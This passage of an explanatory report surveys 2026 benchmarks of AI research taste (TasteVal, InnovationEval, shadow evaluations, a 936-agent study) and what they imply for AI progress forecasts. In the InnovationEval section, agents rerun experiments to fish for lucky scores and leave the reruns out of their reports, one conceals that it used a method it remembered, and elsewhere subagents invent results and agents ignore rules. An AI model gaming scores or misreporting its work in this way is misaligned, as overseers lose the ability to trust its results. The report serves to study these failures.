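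The models matched researchers' problems much more often than their approaches. For example, several groups wanted to reduce the delay in networks that load only some of their parts at a time. A 2026 paper retrained the network to reuse the parts it had just loaded, while one model proposed leaving the network unchanged and predicting which parts it would need. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models struggle mainly with turning a problem into a concrete approach. Hall and Myers found almost the opposite in political science, where new models designed better studies but did not pick better questions. The two findings are compatible, because a problem that other researchers also chose is not necessarily a better one. Approaches are also harder to match because they are more specific. Human papers on machine-learning systems shared a problem with another paper 28% of the time and an approach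 only 4% of the time.

Eleven reviewers scored 192 proposals and papers, without being told which were which, to test whether proposals without a human counterpart were opportunities that everyone else had missed. On a 100-point scale of expected success, proposals with a human counterpart scored 15 points below the papers, and those without one scored 26 points below. This suggests that most of the unusual proposals were weaker ideas. However, the reviewers correctly identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, so their prejudices may have affected the scores. The papers also had an advantage that has little to do with taste, because the researchers had already run the experiments and could drop or repair ideas that failed.

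The ranking of the models is a better reason to doubt that agreement measures taste. Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, matched more human ideas than any other model, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and received 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. A model can evidently raise its agreement with a community by proposing what many people would propose, even if its proposals are poor.

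Scientific Judge can pick out papers that others will find useful before they have had time to say so. This is harder than matching a community's current opinions, and it is a stronger basis for a claim to taste because it is part of what people mean by the word. But Scientific Judge learned from papers whose value had mostly become visible within a few years. Alec Radford's choice to train a network on next-token prediction went against what some of his colleagues expected. An evaluator can learn to recognise choices like this only if its training data covers a long enough period to show that the doubters were wrong.

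## TasteVal: experiment choice compared with human experts

Citations and reviews show whether other researchers agree with a judgment, which is indirect evidence of taste. A more direct test gives models and human experts the same problem and the same computing time, then compares what their experiments achieve. In October 2026 Jaffe and Sherburn did this with TasteVal, a set of eight AI research tasks that they wrote and have not released, so that models can't learn the answers. They recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. They estimate that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was more than twice as efficient with its experiments as the best expert.

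### Separating the choice of experiments from the coding

A model can do well on most research benchmarks by writing good code. TasteVal avoids this by splitting the work between two agents. The model under test, called the Researcher, can read, plan, search the web and describe experiments, but it may not write or run experiment code. A second agent, the Coder, carries out each experiment and reports the result. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8. Human experts direct the same Coder, which isn't told whether a person or a model wrote its instructions.

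Several rules stop the Coder from adding its own judgement. If a description lacks an important detail, the Coder must send it back instead of filling the gap. Its reports may give measurements but no explanations or suggestions, and a monitoring model returns any report that breaks this rule. Another monitor rejects vague descriptions before they reach the Coder. On 30 test descriptions, this second monitor's decisions matched Jaffe and Sherburn's every time.

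An attempt ends after 40 hours of work on one H100 processor, or after 120 hours in total. Only the hours when the processor is busy count towards the 40, so time spent thinking between experiments does not. The Researcher runs one experiment at a time and sees each submission's score on validation data. The final score comes from separate test data that the Researcher never sees.

In the one example Jaffe and Sherburn published, the Researcher chooses 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss on clean text, with every language counting equally. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. To give each language an equal share, the Researcher would have to repeat the Zulu text between four and five times.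 The Researcher must decide whether a fifth pass over the Zulu pages helps more than a first pass over mediocre Chinese ones, and work out how to recognise a good page in either language. The Researcher can run experiments to find out, but each one uses up part of the 40 hours.

### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn express experimental taste as a saving in computing time. If the best expert needs 40 hours on the processor to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model's compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2. In general,

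compute multiplier = expert's hours to reach score s / model's hours to reach score s

where s is the best score that both of them reached. If a model finishes below the expert, the calculation uses the model's final score. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, has a multiplier of 0.07, because the experts matched its final score with about 7% of its computing budget, or less than three hours.

An earlier benchmark project, *TastyBench*, described taste as a multiplier on computing power, on the grounds that a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from less computing. The measure also penalises blind search, because a Researcher that finds a good design only after many failures will have used its hours on them and will have a low multiplier even if the design is excellent.

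The human standard is demanding because the expert's side of the fraction uses the least computing that any expert on the task needed to reach the score. Each model made about six attempts per task, but the main results aren't based only on the best one.

Once a model has passed the experts' best score, a direct comparison shows how quickly it reached that score but not how far it went beyond it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Opus 5.0 and multiply the result by Opus 5.0's estimated advantage over the experts. If a new model were twice as efficient as Opus 5.0 on a task, and Opus 5.0 were 1.3 times as efficient as the experts, the new model would be rated 2.6 times as efficient as the experts. They use GPT-4 in the same way for models at the bottom of the scale. The headline figure for Opus 5.5 depends partly on these indirect comparisons, but comparing every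 model directly with the experts gave a similar rate of progress.

### How the models compared

The table shows selected models at the settings Jaffe and Sherburn used for the main comparison, with 95% intervals in brackets. In the last column, 0 is a naive solution's score and 1 is the best expert's.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |
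| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |

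Of these, only Opus 5.5 is clearly ahead of the best expert. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between tasks. An unusually easy or hard set of tasks would shift most models' multipliers in the same direction, so Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single figure.

Between 2023 and late 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months (interval 6.6 to 54). Since the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, it has doubled every 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0), rising about three doublings from GPT-5.2's 0.28 to Opus 5.5's 2.30. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs, the change of pace fell on the same date in 48% of cases and usually on a nearby release in the others. Without the two newest models, a change of pace still appeared in 82% of the samples. The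 acceleration therefore doesn't depend on one or two exceptional models, though the 3.0-month doubling time is only a rough estimate.

An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the other agents and the processor. An expert's attempt cost $9,123, mostly in salary, so a company could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times for the same money.

The experts may have found the set-up more awkward than the models did. Monitors rejected 5.6 of their descriptions per attempt, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, and three-quarters of those rejections were for missing detail. The rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of processor time, which suggests the experts were still learning what the Coder needed. Rejections did not count towards the 40 hours, and no expert ran out of total time, so the effect on the scores may be small. But some experts might have done better writing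 their own code.

Separating the two jobs made little difference for at least one model. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did both jobs itself and 0.84 with a separate Coder. Working alone, it fitted about three times as many training runs into the same budget, with no measurable benefit, but it scored its work only about half as often and was slightly more likely to pursue results whose validation scores were high by luck.

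### Why final scores rose more slowly

The final scores show no significant change of pace. They have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with an interval of 8.4 to 29.8 months. Both trends can be true, because research on a fixed problem has diminishing returns.

Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model that scores 0.8 after 40 hours has a compute multiplier of 10/40 = 0.25, and one that scores 1.0 has a multiplier of 1. The second model's final score is only 25% higher, but its multiplier is four times as high. Similarly, in the real results, the final score rose by 13% from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, while the compute multiplier rose by a factor of 2.7.

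The compute multiplier could therefore grow faster even if models were improving no faster than before. Where the expert's curve is nearly flat, each further gain in score corresponds to a larger reduction in the compute needed, and the leading models reached that part of the curve in 2026. Shorter budgets provide a rough check because they give the curves less time to flatten. With budgets under 40 hours, the compute multiplier's recent doubling time gets longer, while the final score's gets shorter, falling to 10.5 months at five hours. The two trends therefore move closer together, as we would expect if flattening explains part of the gap.

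Some of the acceleration may be a real change in the models. The test for a change in the final scores also pointed to December 2025, but the result was not significant (p = 0.12). With only eight tasks, a modest change would be easy to miss. In any case, the saving in computing time matters to anyone who has to pay for experiments. A company that has spare processors and wants the best possible result would care more about the final score, where the lead over the best expert is small.

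The models ranked almost the same after five hours as after 40, with a correlation of 0.94, so the better models were already ahead when they had few results to learn from. This suggests that they made better initial choices, although a model could do so by remembering published recipes.

Newer models were better at continuing to improve late in an attempt. After the thirtieth hour, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs improved on their chosen solution, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Older models such as o1 often got little further than their first working solution and spent the remaining time adjusting its settings.

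### How original the solutions were

To find out what kind of ideas earned these scores, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 label 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models. It could search the literature for up to 100 steps before choosing a label. A "tuned" submission follows an existing recipe with adjusted settings. A "composed" one combines published components in a way nobody had published, and a "modified" one changes the structure of at least one component. An "invented" one has a structural component that does not exist in the literature.

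None of the 540 was invented. Jaffe and Sherburn also labelled about 1,600 other experiments, including failed and rejected ones, from the most successful tenth of runs, and found no inventions. Most submissions from runs with a multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, and most in every higher group were composed. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, no more than one in 30 of any model's submissions was modified. So as models improved, they moved from adjusting known recipes to combining and sometimes altering them.

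The experts' submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, with no inventions. The lack of inventions shouldn't be held against the models alone, since 40 hours on one processor may be too little for anyone to develop a new component and show that it works. But the experts made only about two dozen submissions, so the data rule out frequent invention much less firmly for them than for the models. If an expert invented something in one attempt out of ten, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing no inventions in 24 attempts.

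### How models handled noise

In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn read, models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Without repeats, a lucky run can look like a real improvement, a problem that also made ASI-Arch's results uncertain.

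Fable 5.1 also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas experts usually changed one thing at a time. It seldom cancelled these experiments once they had started, except when there was a bug. Fable 5.1 cancelled 0.6 experiments per attempt, compared with 5.4 for experts. Because one experiment could include several training runs, the number of experiments is a poor measure of how much each side searched. Experts proposed about 49 experiments per attempt and Opus 5.5 about 24, but Opus 5.5 may have trained just as many networks.

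Models may have done so well despite these habits partly because Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to have low scoring noise. The experts' caution would be more useful in research where a real improvement is smaller than the variation between runs.

### Predicting results and thinking for longer

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how well models forecast results. They took 1,173 experiments from the main runs on four tasks and asked models to predict each validation score from the description and the scores of earlier experiments in the same run. They divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores up to that point. For example, if scores had changed by an average of 0.02 and a prediction missed by 0.01, the scaled error was 0.5.

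Predicting that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster could not get below about 0.211, because repeating the training with a different seed changes the score. Since GPT-4 Turbo, models' average error has fallen by about 0.05 a year, and the best models have closed half the gap between 0.608 and 0.211. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030 (range: October 2029 to December 2031).

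This is much slower than the compute multiplier's growth since December, so better numerical forecasts are probably not the main reason for the jump. A Researcher can choose experiments well without them. It may only need to know which of two experiments is more promising, or which would be more informative whatever the result.

Extra thinking also appears to help. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 rose from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn then built a version that had to keep working while an experiment ran, until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. On six tasks, this version was 1.38 times as efficient as ordinary Opus 5.0 at maximum effort and cost 53% more. The interval for that ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be chance.

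The model also worked differently. It read more widely, often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results, and listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. Good researchers do the same. Since the weights were identical in every version, some of what TasteVal measures depends on how long a model thinks and how it uses that time. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero's network played Go far better with search than without it. In TasteVal, reasoning replaces some experiments and, unlike them, uses none of the 40 hours.

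### Withholding the measure of success

Researchers at the frontier rarely have a fast, accurate score to aim for and often have to create their own. Jaffe and Sherburn imitated this on four tasks by removing the validation data and the scoring function. The Researcher knew that its submission would be scored on hidden data but not how the scoring worked.

Without the scoring function, Opus 5.0's multiplier on these four tasks fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both fell by about a factor of two, but four tasks are too few to rule out that the scoring function made no difference. The lower figures also compare models without the scoring function to experts who had it, and the experts might have done just as much worse without it.

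In almost every run, the model responded by building its own evaluation set. Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden data would be like and looked for public datasets to match. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real scores poorly. Designing a good substitute measure takes judgement that the ordinary tasks don't require, and the newer model showed more of it here. But both models lost a similar proportion of their efficiency, so the experiment gives no evidence that this kind of judgement is improving faster or slower than other kinds.

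### Optimising a metric or exercising taste

Someone could accept all these results and still argue that they have little to do with taste, because TasteVal measures how quickly a model can improve a metric that somebody else chose, while taste is largely knowing which metric is worth improving.

Jaffe and Sherburn concede that TasteVal leaves out the choice of problems. Every task comes with clean data and quick scoring, and fits on one processor. They gave their tasks an average score of 7.5 on a list of 16 features that make real work messy, compared with about 3.7 for an earlier set from the evaluator METR. But they add that the missing features are among the most important in frontier research. They attribute most of the progress so far to "shallow and moderate optimization", meaning better tuning and moderately difficult adaptation of known methods. If further gains require new ideas,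 progress may slow.

The objection is wrong if it means that improving a given number takes no judgement. The human experts worked towards the same numbers, mostly by combining known components, and few people would say that an expert who reached them in half the time had merely optimised harder. The number of trials doesn't explain the result, because everyone had the same computing budget and Opus 4.8 gained nothing from three times as many training runs.

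The objection succeeds against broader readings of the result. Hall and Myers, for instance, describe the finding as a doubling every three months in AI's ability to "self-direct research". But a Researcher in TasteVal chooses only its experiments, not the research question. The drop when the scoring function is removed also suggests that part of the models' efficiency depends on having a reliable score to follow, as the objection would predict, though the evidence from four tasks is thin.

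Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, a separate benchmark, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared the answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement between researchers. The closely related Fable 5.1 did at least roughly as well as the best experts on TasteVal, but the results don't conflict because the benchmarks test different abilities. Baig and colleagues tested whether a model values the same proposals as experts do before anyone has carried them out, and a model that disagrees with the experts could occasionally be right. Jaffe and Sherburn tested what a model achieves once the research problem has been chosen. Success on TasteVal doesn't automatically extend to open-ended research, where Owen (2026), in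 *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reports early evidence that AI still falls short.

### Where the skill came from

TasteVal measures how skilled a model is but doesn't show how it acquired that skill. Opus 5.5 differs from GPT-4 in its pretraining data, size, reward training and much else, and Jaffe and Sherburn did not test any model before and after reward training alone. In their comparisons with fixed weights, they varied only the amount of thinking, the division of labour and the information about scoring.

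The closest such comparison among the 20 models is between GPT-4o and o1, the first model that OpenAI trained with rewards on a large scale to reason before answering. Their multipliers were 0.06 and 0.07. This small difference is at most a hint that early reward training on mathematics and programming did little for experimental taste, because the two models differ in other ways, GPT-4o needed a simpler set-up since it could not reliably use tools for long, and the intervals for such weak models are very wide.

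Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that AI companies may not yet be training directly for experimental taste, so the gains since December would be a by-product of general improvement. If those gains came from training on other tasks, that would be encouraging for Greenblatt's argument, because companies could get more by rewarding the choice of experiments directly. But the gains could equally have come mostly from better pretraining. If companies have in fact been training on small research tasks, as Greenblatt presumes, TasteVal may be measuring performance on problems much like those the models practised on, even though keeping its tasks secret protects against memorised answers.

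### What the trend does to forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters want a number for taste because choosing better experiments produces more progress from a fixed supply of processors. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses such a number in the model it presents in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model predicts when AI will reach milestones such as superintelligence, defined as being much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Until recently, the forecasters had to set the taste figures by judgement. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, reports that early TasteVal results led Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, to assume faster progress in taste. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of its forecasters, did not change his estimate because it was already higher.

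Jaffe and Sherburn calculated how their full results would change Kokotajlo's August forecast. They first related the compute multiplier to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of models' general capability. Since GPT-5.2, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, whereas Kokotajlo's parameters implied a doubling about every 8 points. The August update gives the current pace as 15 points a year. At that pace, the multiplier would double in under four months on Jaffe and Sherburn's estimate, compared with more than six months on Kokotajlo's parameters.

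Putting 4.6 into the model moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028, and raises the probability of reaching it before 2030 from 46% to 69%. It also raises the probability of a "taste-only singularity" from 51% to 88%. In that scenario, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last.

Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They assume that the trend since December continues, that taste grows as fast in frontier research as on tasks that need one processor, and that the parts of taste they did not measure, including the choice of problems, improve at the same rate. The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because models perform so differently on the two kinds of test. The 95% interval for the doubling runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes Kokotajlo's original figure of 8. TasteVal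 was also not wholly independent of the forecast, since Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead advised on its design.

A second calculation uses Tom Cunningham and colleagues' economic model of when AI could sustain its own progress without more money or people. Effective experimental computing doubles every 4.6 points, so it grows by about 16% per point (a logarithmic rate of ln 2/4.6 ≈ 0.151). If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, this is enough for self-sustaining progress over most of the range that Cunningham's team considers plausible for the effect of better researchers on the speed of research. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, it is enough only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the spending.

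The AI Futures forecast has since changed for other reasons. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that by some point in 2027 there will be an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers, if nobody deliberately slows development. Their most important evidence was a METR estimate of Anthropic's current rate of progress, from which they infer that AI has already made progress about 1.7 times faster. They tried several methods, and extending the recent trend in research taste gave a date of July or September 2027.

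In the runs of Lifland and colleagues' full model that matched METR's estimate, AI's research taste in September 2026 typically equaled that of a median human researcher. That is well below what TasteVal would imply if Opus 5.5's lead over the best expert applied to research as a whole.

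## InnovationEval and shadow evaluations: open research questions

TasteVal gives a model clean data, a fast and accurate score, and problems that familiar techniques can solve. In 2026 two groups tested models on research that lacks some of these advantages, and the models did much worse. In InnovationEval, which the research group Epoch AI published in October, agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the shadow evaluations, published in August, agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors then graded the results.

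### The method the agents had to match

The target in InnovationEval was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a form of reward training that Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. Ordinary reward training gives a model one score for a whole attempt, so one bad line in a program counts against every token in it. But the software that checks the program often also returns an error message. SDPO puts such feedback, or an attempt that succeeded, into a new prompt and has the same model recompute the probability of each token in its original attempt. If a program crashed because it divided by zero, for example, adding the error message to the prompt should make the faulty line much less probable and leave the rest about as probable as before. Training then moves the model's ordinary probabilities towards the ones computed with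 the added information.

The *TRL documentation*, the manual of a software library for training language models, shows how to combine this with ordinary reward training:

loss = (1 − w) × reward-training loss + w × self-distillation loss

Setting w to 0 gives the ordinary method, and setting it to 1 trains only on the model's own reassessment. Like the search in AlphaGo Zero, SDPO provides a target for every step without a stronger model. Inventing it required noticing that the usual reward discards the explanation of what went wrong, and that a model can often use this explanation to correct itself.

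### Fifteen per cent of the human gain

Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours each. Each had to invent, implement and test a new post-training technique that improved on a strong existing method. Owen reports the results as a share of SDPO's gain over that method. For example, if the existing method solved 50% of problems and SDPO solved 60%, a technique that solved 53.5% would have achieved 35% of the gain.

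On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the technique within the task's scope, the share fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

The agents' reports gave a better impression than this. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. The best score from ten repeats of a run is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true average. The agents' transcripts show that both recognised the problem and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measures.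 Sol left its own reruns out of its report.

Both reports also described their new mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen thinks the reruns were probably reward hacking but leaves open how far the agents meant to deceive. Whatever their intent, a company would have to check every result, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the research. These agents understood noise well enough to exploit it by repeating experiments until they got lucky scores, whereas models on TasteVal rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a good score was luck.

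### When the models already knew the method

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, came out before Epoch finished its report. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of remembering its details. Their results therefore show how well a model can carry out a good idea it already has, but they can't measure invention.

Using a partial version of SDPO, GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model. It never mentioned SDPO in its account of the work, though it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but dropped it after several experiments with poor results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

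Owen concludes that execution is a bottleneck as well as ideas. This makes the 15% harder to interpret, because a model that falls short when given the paper would also fall short if it had invented the method itself. Comparing each model's score with its score when given the paper would measure invention better. Fable 5.1's attempt also shows how closely invention and execution are connected. Its method works, but either a bug or the wrong settings made it look bad. A researcher with good experimental taste might have suspected the implementation before the idea.

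InnovationEval has used only one target so far, SDPO, which may be unusually hard to match. The agents could use a different method, since Epoch scored the gain and not the resemblance to SDPO, but the gain they had to match came from a published success. Most research projects produce nothing as good. Epoch compared the agents with a finished paper, not with people who had the same 3,000 GPU-hours. If a strong human team found such a method in one project out of ten, two teams would both fail 81% of the time. The test is therefore good evidence that these models can't reliably produce notable inventions on demand, but it doesn't show how far they are behind a typical researcher.

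### Two unpublished papers

InnovationEval gave agents a score to raise, whereas *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave them only a research question. The questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents could not have memorised the findings or looked them up. The researchers who had written the papers set out their questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets.

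The first question was whether changes to a language model's weights can be used to separate, measure and control its personality traits. The second concerned TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data and can lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from its examples. The agent had to design an alarm that detects this drop before the correct answers are available, and to show why the alarm worked particularly well for this kind of network.

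Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions through OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use tools and manage copies of itself. For each question, it had $3,000 for model usage, a separate computing budget for experiments, and access to the open web. It could request reviews of its drafts from a copy of itself that saw only the paper and from three outside AI reviewing tools. The original deadline was five days, but the researchers added a sixth when the agents reported that their drafts weren't good enough. The researchers also fixed a software bug and asked for more readable drafts.

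The human authors rejected both papers. On a scale where 6 is a strong accept, the personality paper got a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1. The highest mark for any quality was 3 out of 4, for the personality paper's originality. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute thought that paper had one significant finding, that a model can take on the style of harmful training examples without giving harmful answers. The literature reviews also impressed the authors, who found the agents' first ideas similar to their own early ones.

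Before seeing any results, twelve of Kirgis's co-authors estimated the chance of at least a weak accept. Their median estimate was 30%. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about likely failures expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not fix. But the agents managed the engineering without human help, apart from the bug in OpenClaw. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote programs to reproduce their results.

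### Five ways the projects failed

Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours on the agents' records and found five recurring problems. The most basic was poor judgement about what counts as good research. The personality agent picked five traits by hand, such as cheerful and formal. It trained models on text typical of each trait, then measured success mainly by counting words typical of that trait. A model could score well by learning only the vocabulary. The TabPFN agent tested its alarm mostly on artificial changes to the data. The alarm scored 0.76 on these and 0.60 on real changes, where guessing would score 0.5.

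The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. Their AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, and no draft passed the agents' own review process in about fifteen rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They gave the most damaging objections about as much weight as the minor ones.

The agents also rarely backtracked. The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. With about 110 hours left, it decided to argue that no such alarm could exist, and it never returned to the search. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded the paper, agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tested don't work. The agent's mistake was to conclude from a few failures that nothing else would work. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled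 on one approach after five hours.

The fourth problem was poor awareness of resources. Both agents spent less than half of the money they were given for their own use, and one declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline even though its reviewer had just rejected the paper. Lastly, the agents lost track of instructions as the days went on. They ignored rules on how long to explore, and both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

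The first three problems are failures of experimental taste, because they concern which experiments to run, what the results mean and when to change course. The last two are mostly failures of execution, which better software might fix by reminding the agent of its rules and budgets. The two categories overlap, because stopping early also involves judging whether more work would help. Kirgis's co-authors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on early conclusions.

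Dishonesty played little part. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence went against them. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught every case. This differs sharply from InnovationEval, and the choice of model explains only part of the difference. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it tested with the same tools. Yet when Kirgis's team gave Sol the TabPFN question, it preregistered its hypotheses and reported a negative result. Whether the agent had a score to raise may have mattered more, though a few runs can't establish this.

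If an AI reviewer could reliably recognise good research, developers could use its verdicts as rewards to teach models this kind of judgement, much as Inherent did with Faraday. Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in this but point out that both papers the AI reviewers saw were bad, so the reviewers might have rejected anything. To find out, someone would have to show them good papers too.

### How fair the grading and set-up were

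The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which could have biased them. The reviewer of the personality paper did complain in a side note that it "basically misses the point of our paper". But the main criticisms concerned small datasets, a circular measure and unsupported conclusions, and AI reviewers with no knowledge of the human papers raised many of the same points. Some graders were also co-authors of the evaluation. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), two of the evaluation's leaders acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI, and they want people who disagree with them to help run future tests.

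Two rejections are also a very small sample. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would fail twice in a row 25% of the time. But the marks were well below borderline, and two earlier trial runs with less reasoning failed in similar ways.

A different set-up might have produced better work. A conflict between OpenClaw and Claude forced the researchers to reset the TabPFN session 14 times and the personality session five times, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt the resets mattered much, because the two papers had the same weaknesses despite the different numbers of resets. When they repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, Sol found a real dataset to test on but again ran experiments too small to support its conclusions. It made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the whole $3,000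 in just over two days. The team had put less work into this set-up, so the result is weak evidence of how well Sol could do.

The task may have encouraged one of the failures, because the agents had to produce a paper and had no option to report that they had nothing worth publishing. Writing up a negative result is reasonable under that constraint, though a good researcher would probably have tried more ideas first.

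### Nine hundred and thirty-six agents

A much larger study from November found the same combination of careful work and few new ideas. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv led the project, and *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes it in detail. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and exchanged messages. People provided the equipment and the topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

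The researchers matched 202 of the agents' studies with human preprints from the same months and had two Gemini models rate the papers with authorship hidden. On a ten-point scale, the agents' papers scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour and 0.39 lower for novelty. The agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. The true novelty gap may be larger, because *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* found that language models overrate the novelty of AI-generated ideas.

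A second comparison concerned continual learning, the problem of teaching a network new things without making it forget old ones. It covered 125 agent studies and 166 human papers from major conferences.

| Share of papers (%) | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20 | 90 |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11 | 76 |

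Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test the agents had built themselves and did not propose a solution. Comparing them with the human papers exaggerates the difference, because conferences selected the human papers and tend to prefer new methods that work, while nobody filtered the agents' studies this way. But the difference is so large that selection is unlikely to explain all of it.

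The agents also often misread negative results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that there was no effect, much as the TabPFN agent had done. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring. This resembles the mode collapse in the Stanford experiment, but it happened without training, because the agents had a shared score to follow.

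### METR's tasks without a simple score

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), presents METR's evidence on how well public models do work that could speed up AI research. Some of the tasks depended on judgement. In one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

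Designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring, which is close to what TasteVal leaves out. METR's ratings of models' designs rose in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Clearing the bar evidently didn't mean that METR could use the design. These ratings are judgements by one organisation's staff, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

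### Why models can still beat experts on TasteVal

On TasteVal, the best model was more than twice as efficient as the best expert. The age of the models can't fully explain their poor results on open questions, because Opus 4.8 came close to the best expert on TasteVal, and the authors still rejected both of its papers.

Feedback is probably a larger part of the explanation. On TasteVal, models can soon see from their scores when an idea has failed, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves what counted as progress, and they chose easy tests. Models were also less efficient on TasteVal when they had no scoring function. The problem would be worse in frontier research if researchers can try the largest experiments only a few times, as Greenblatt and Patel discussed.

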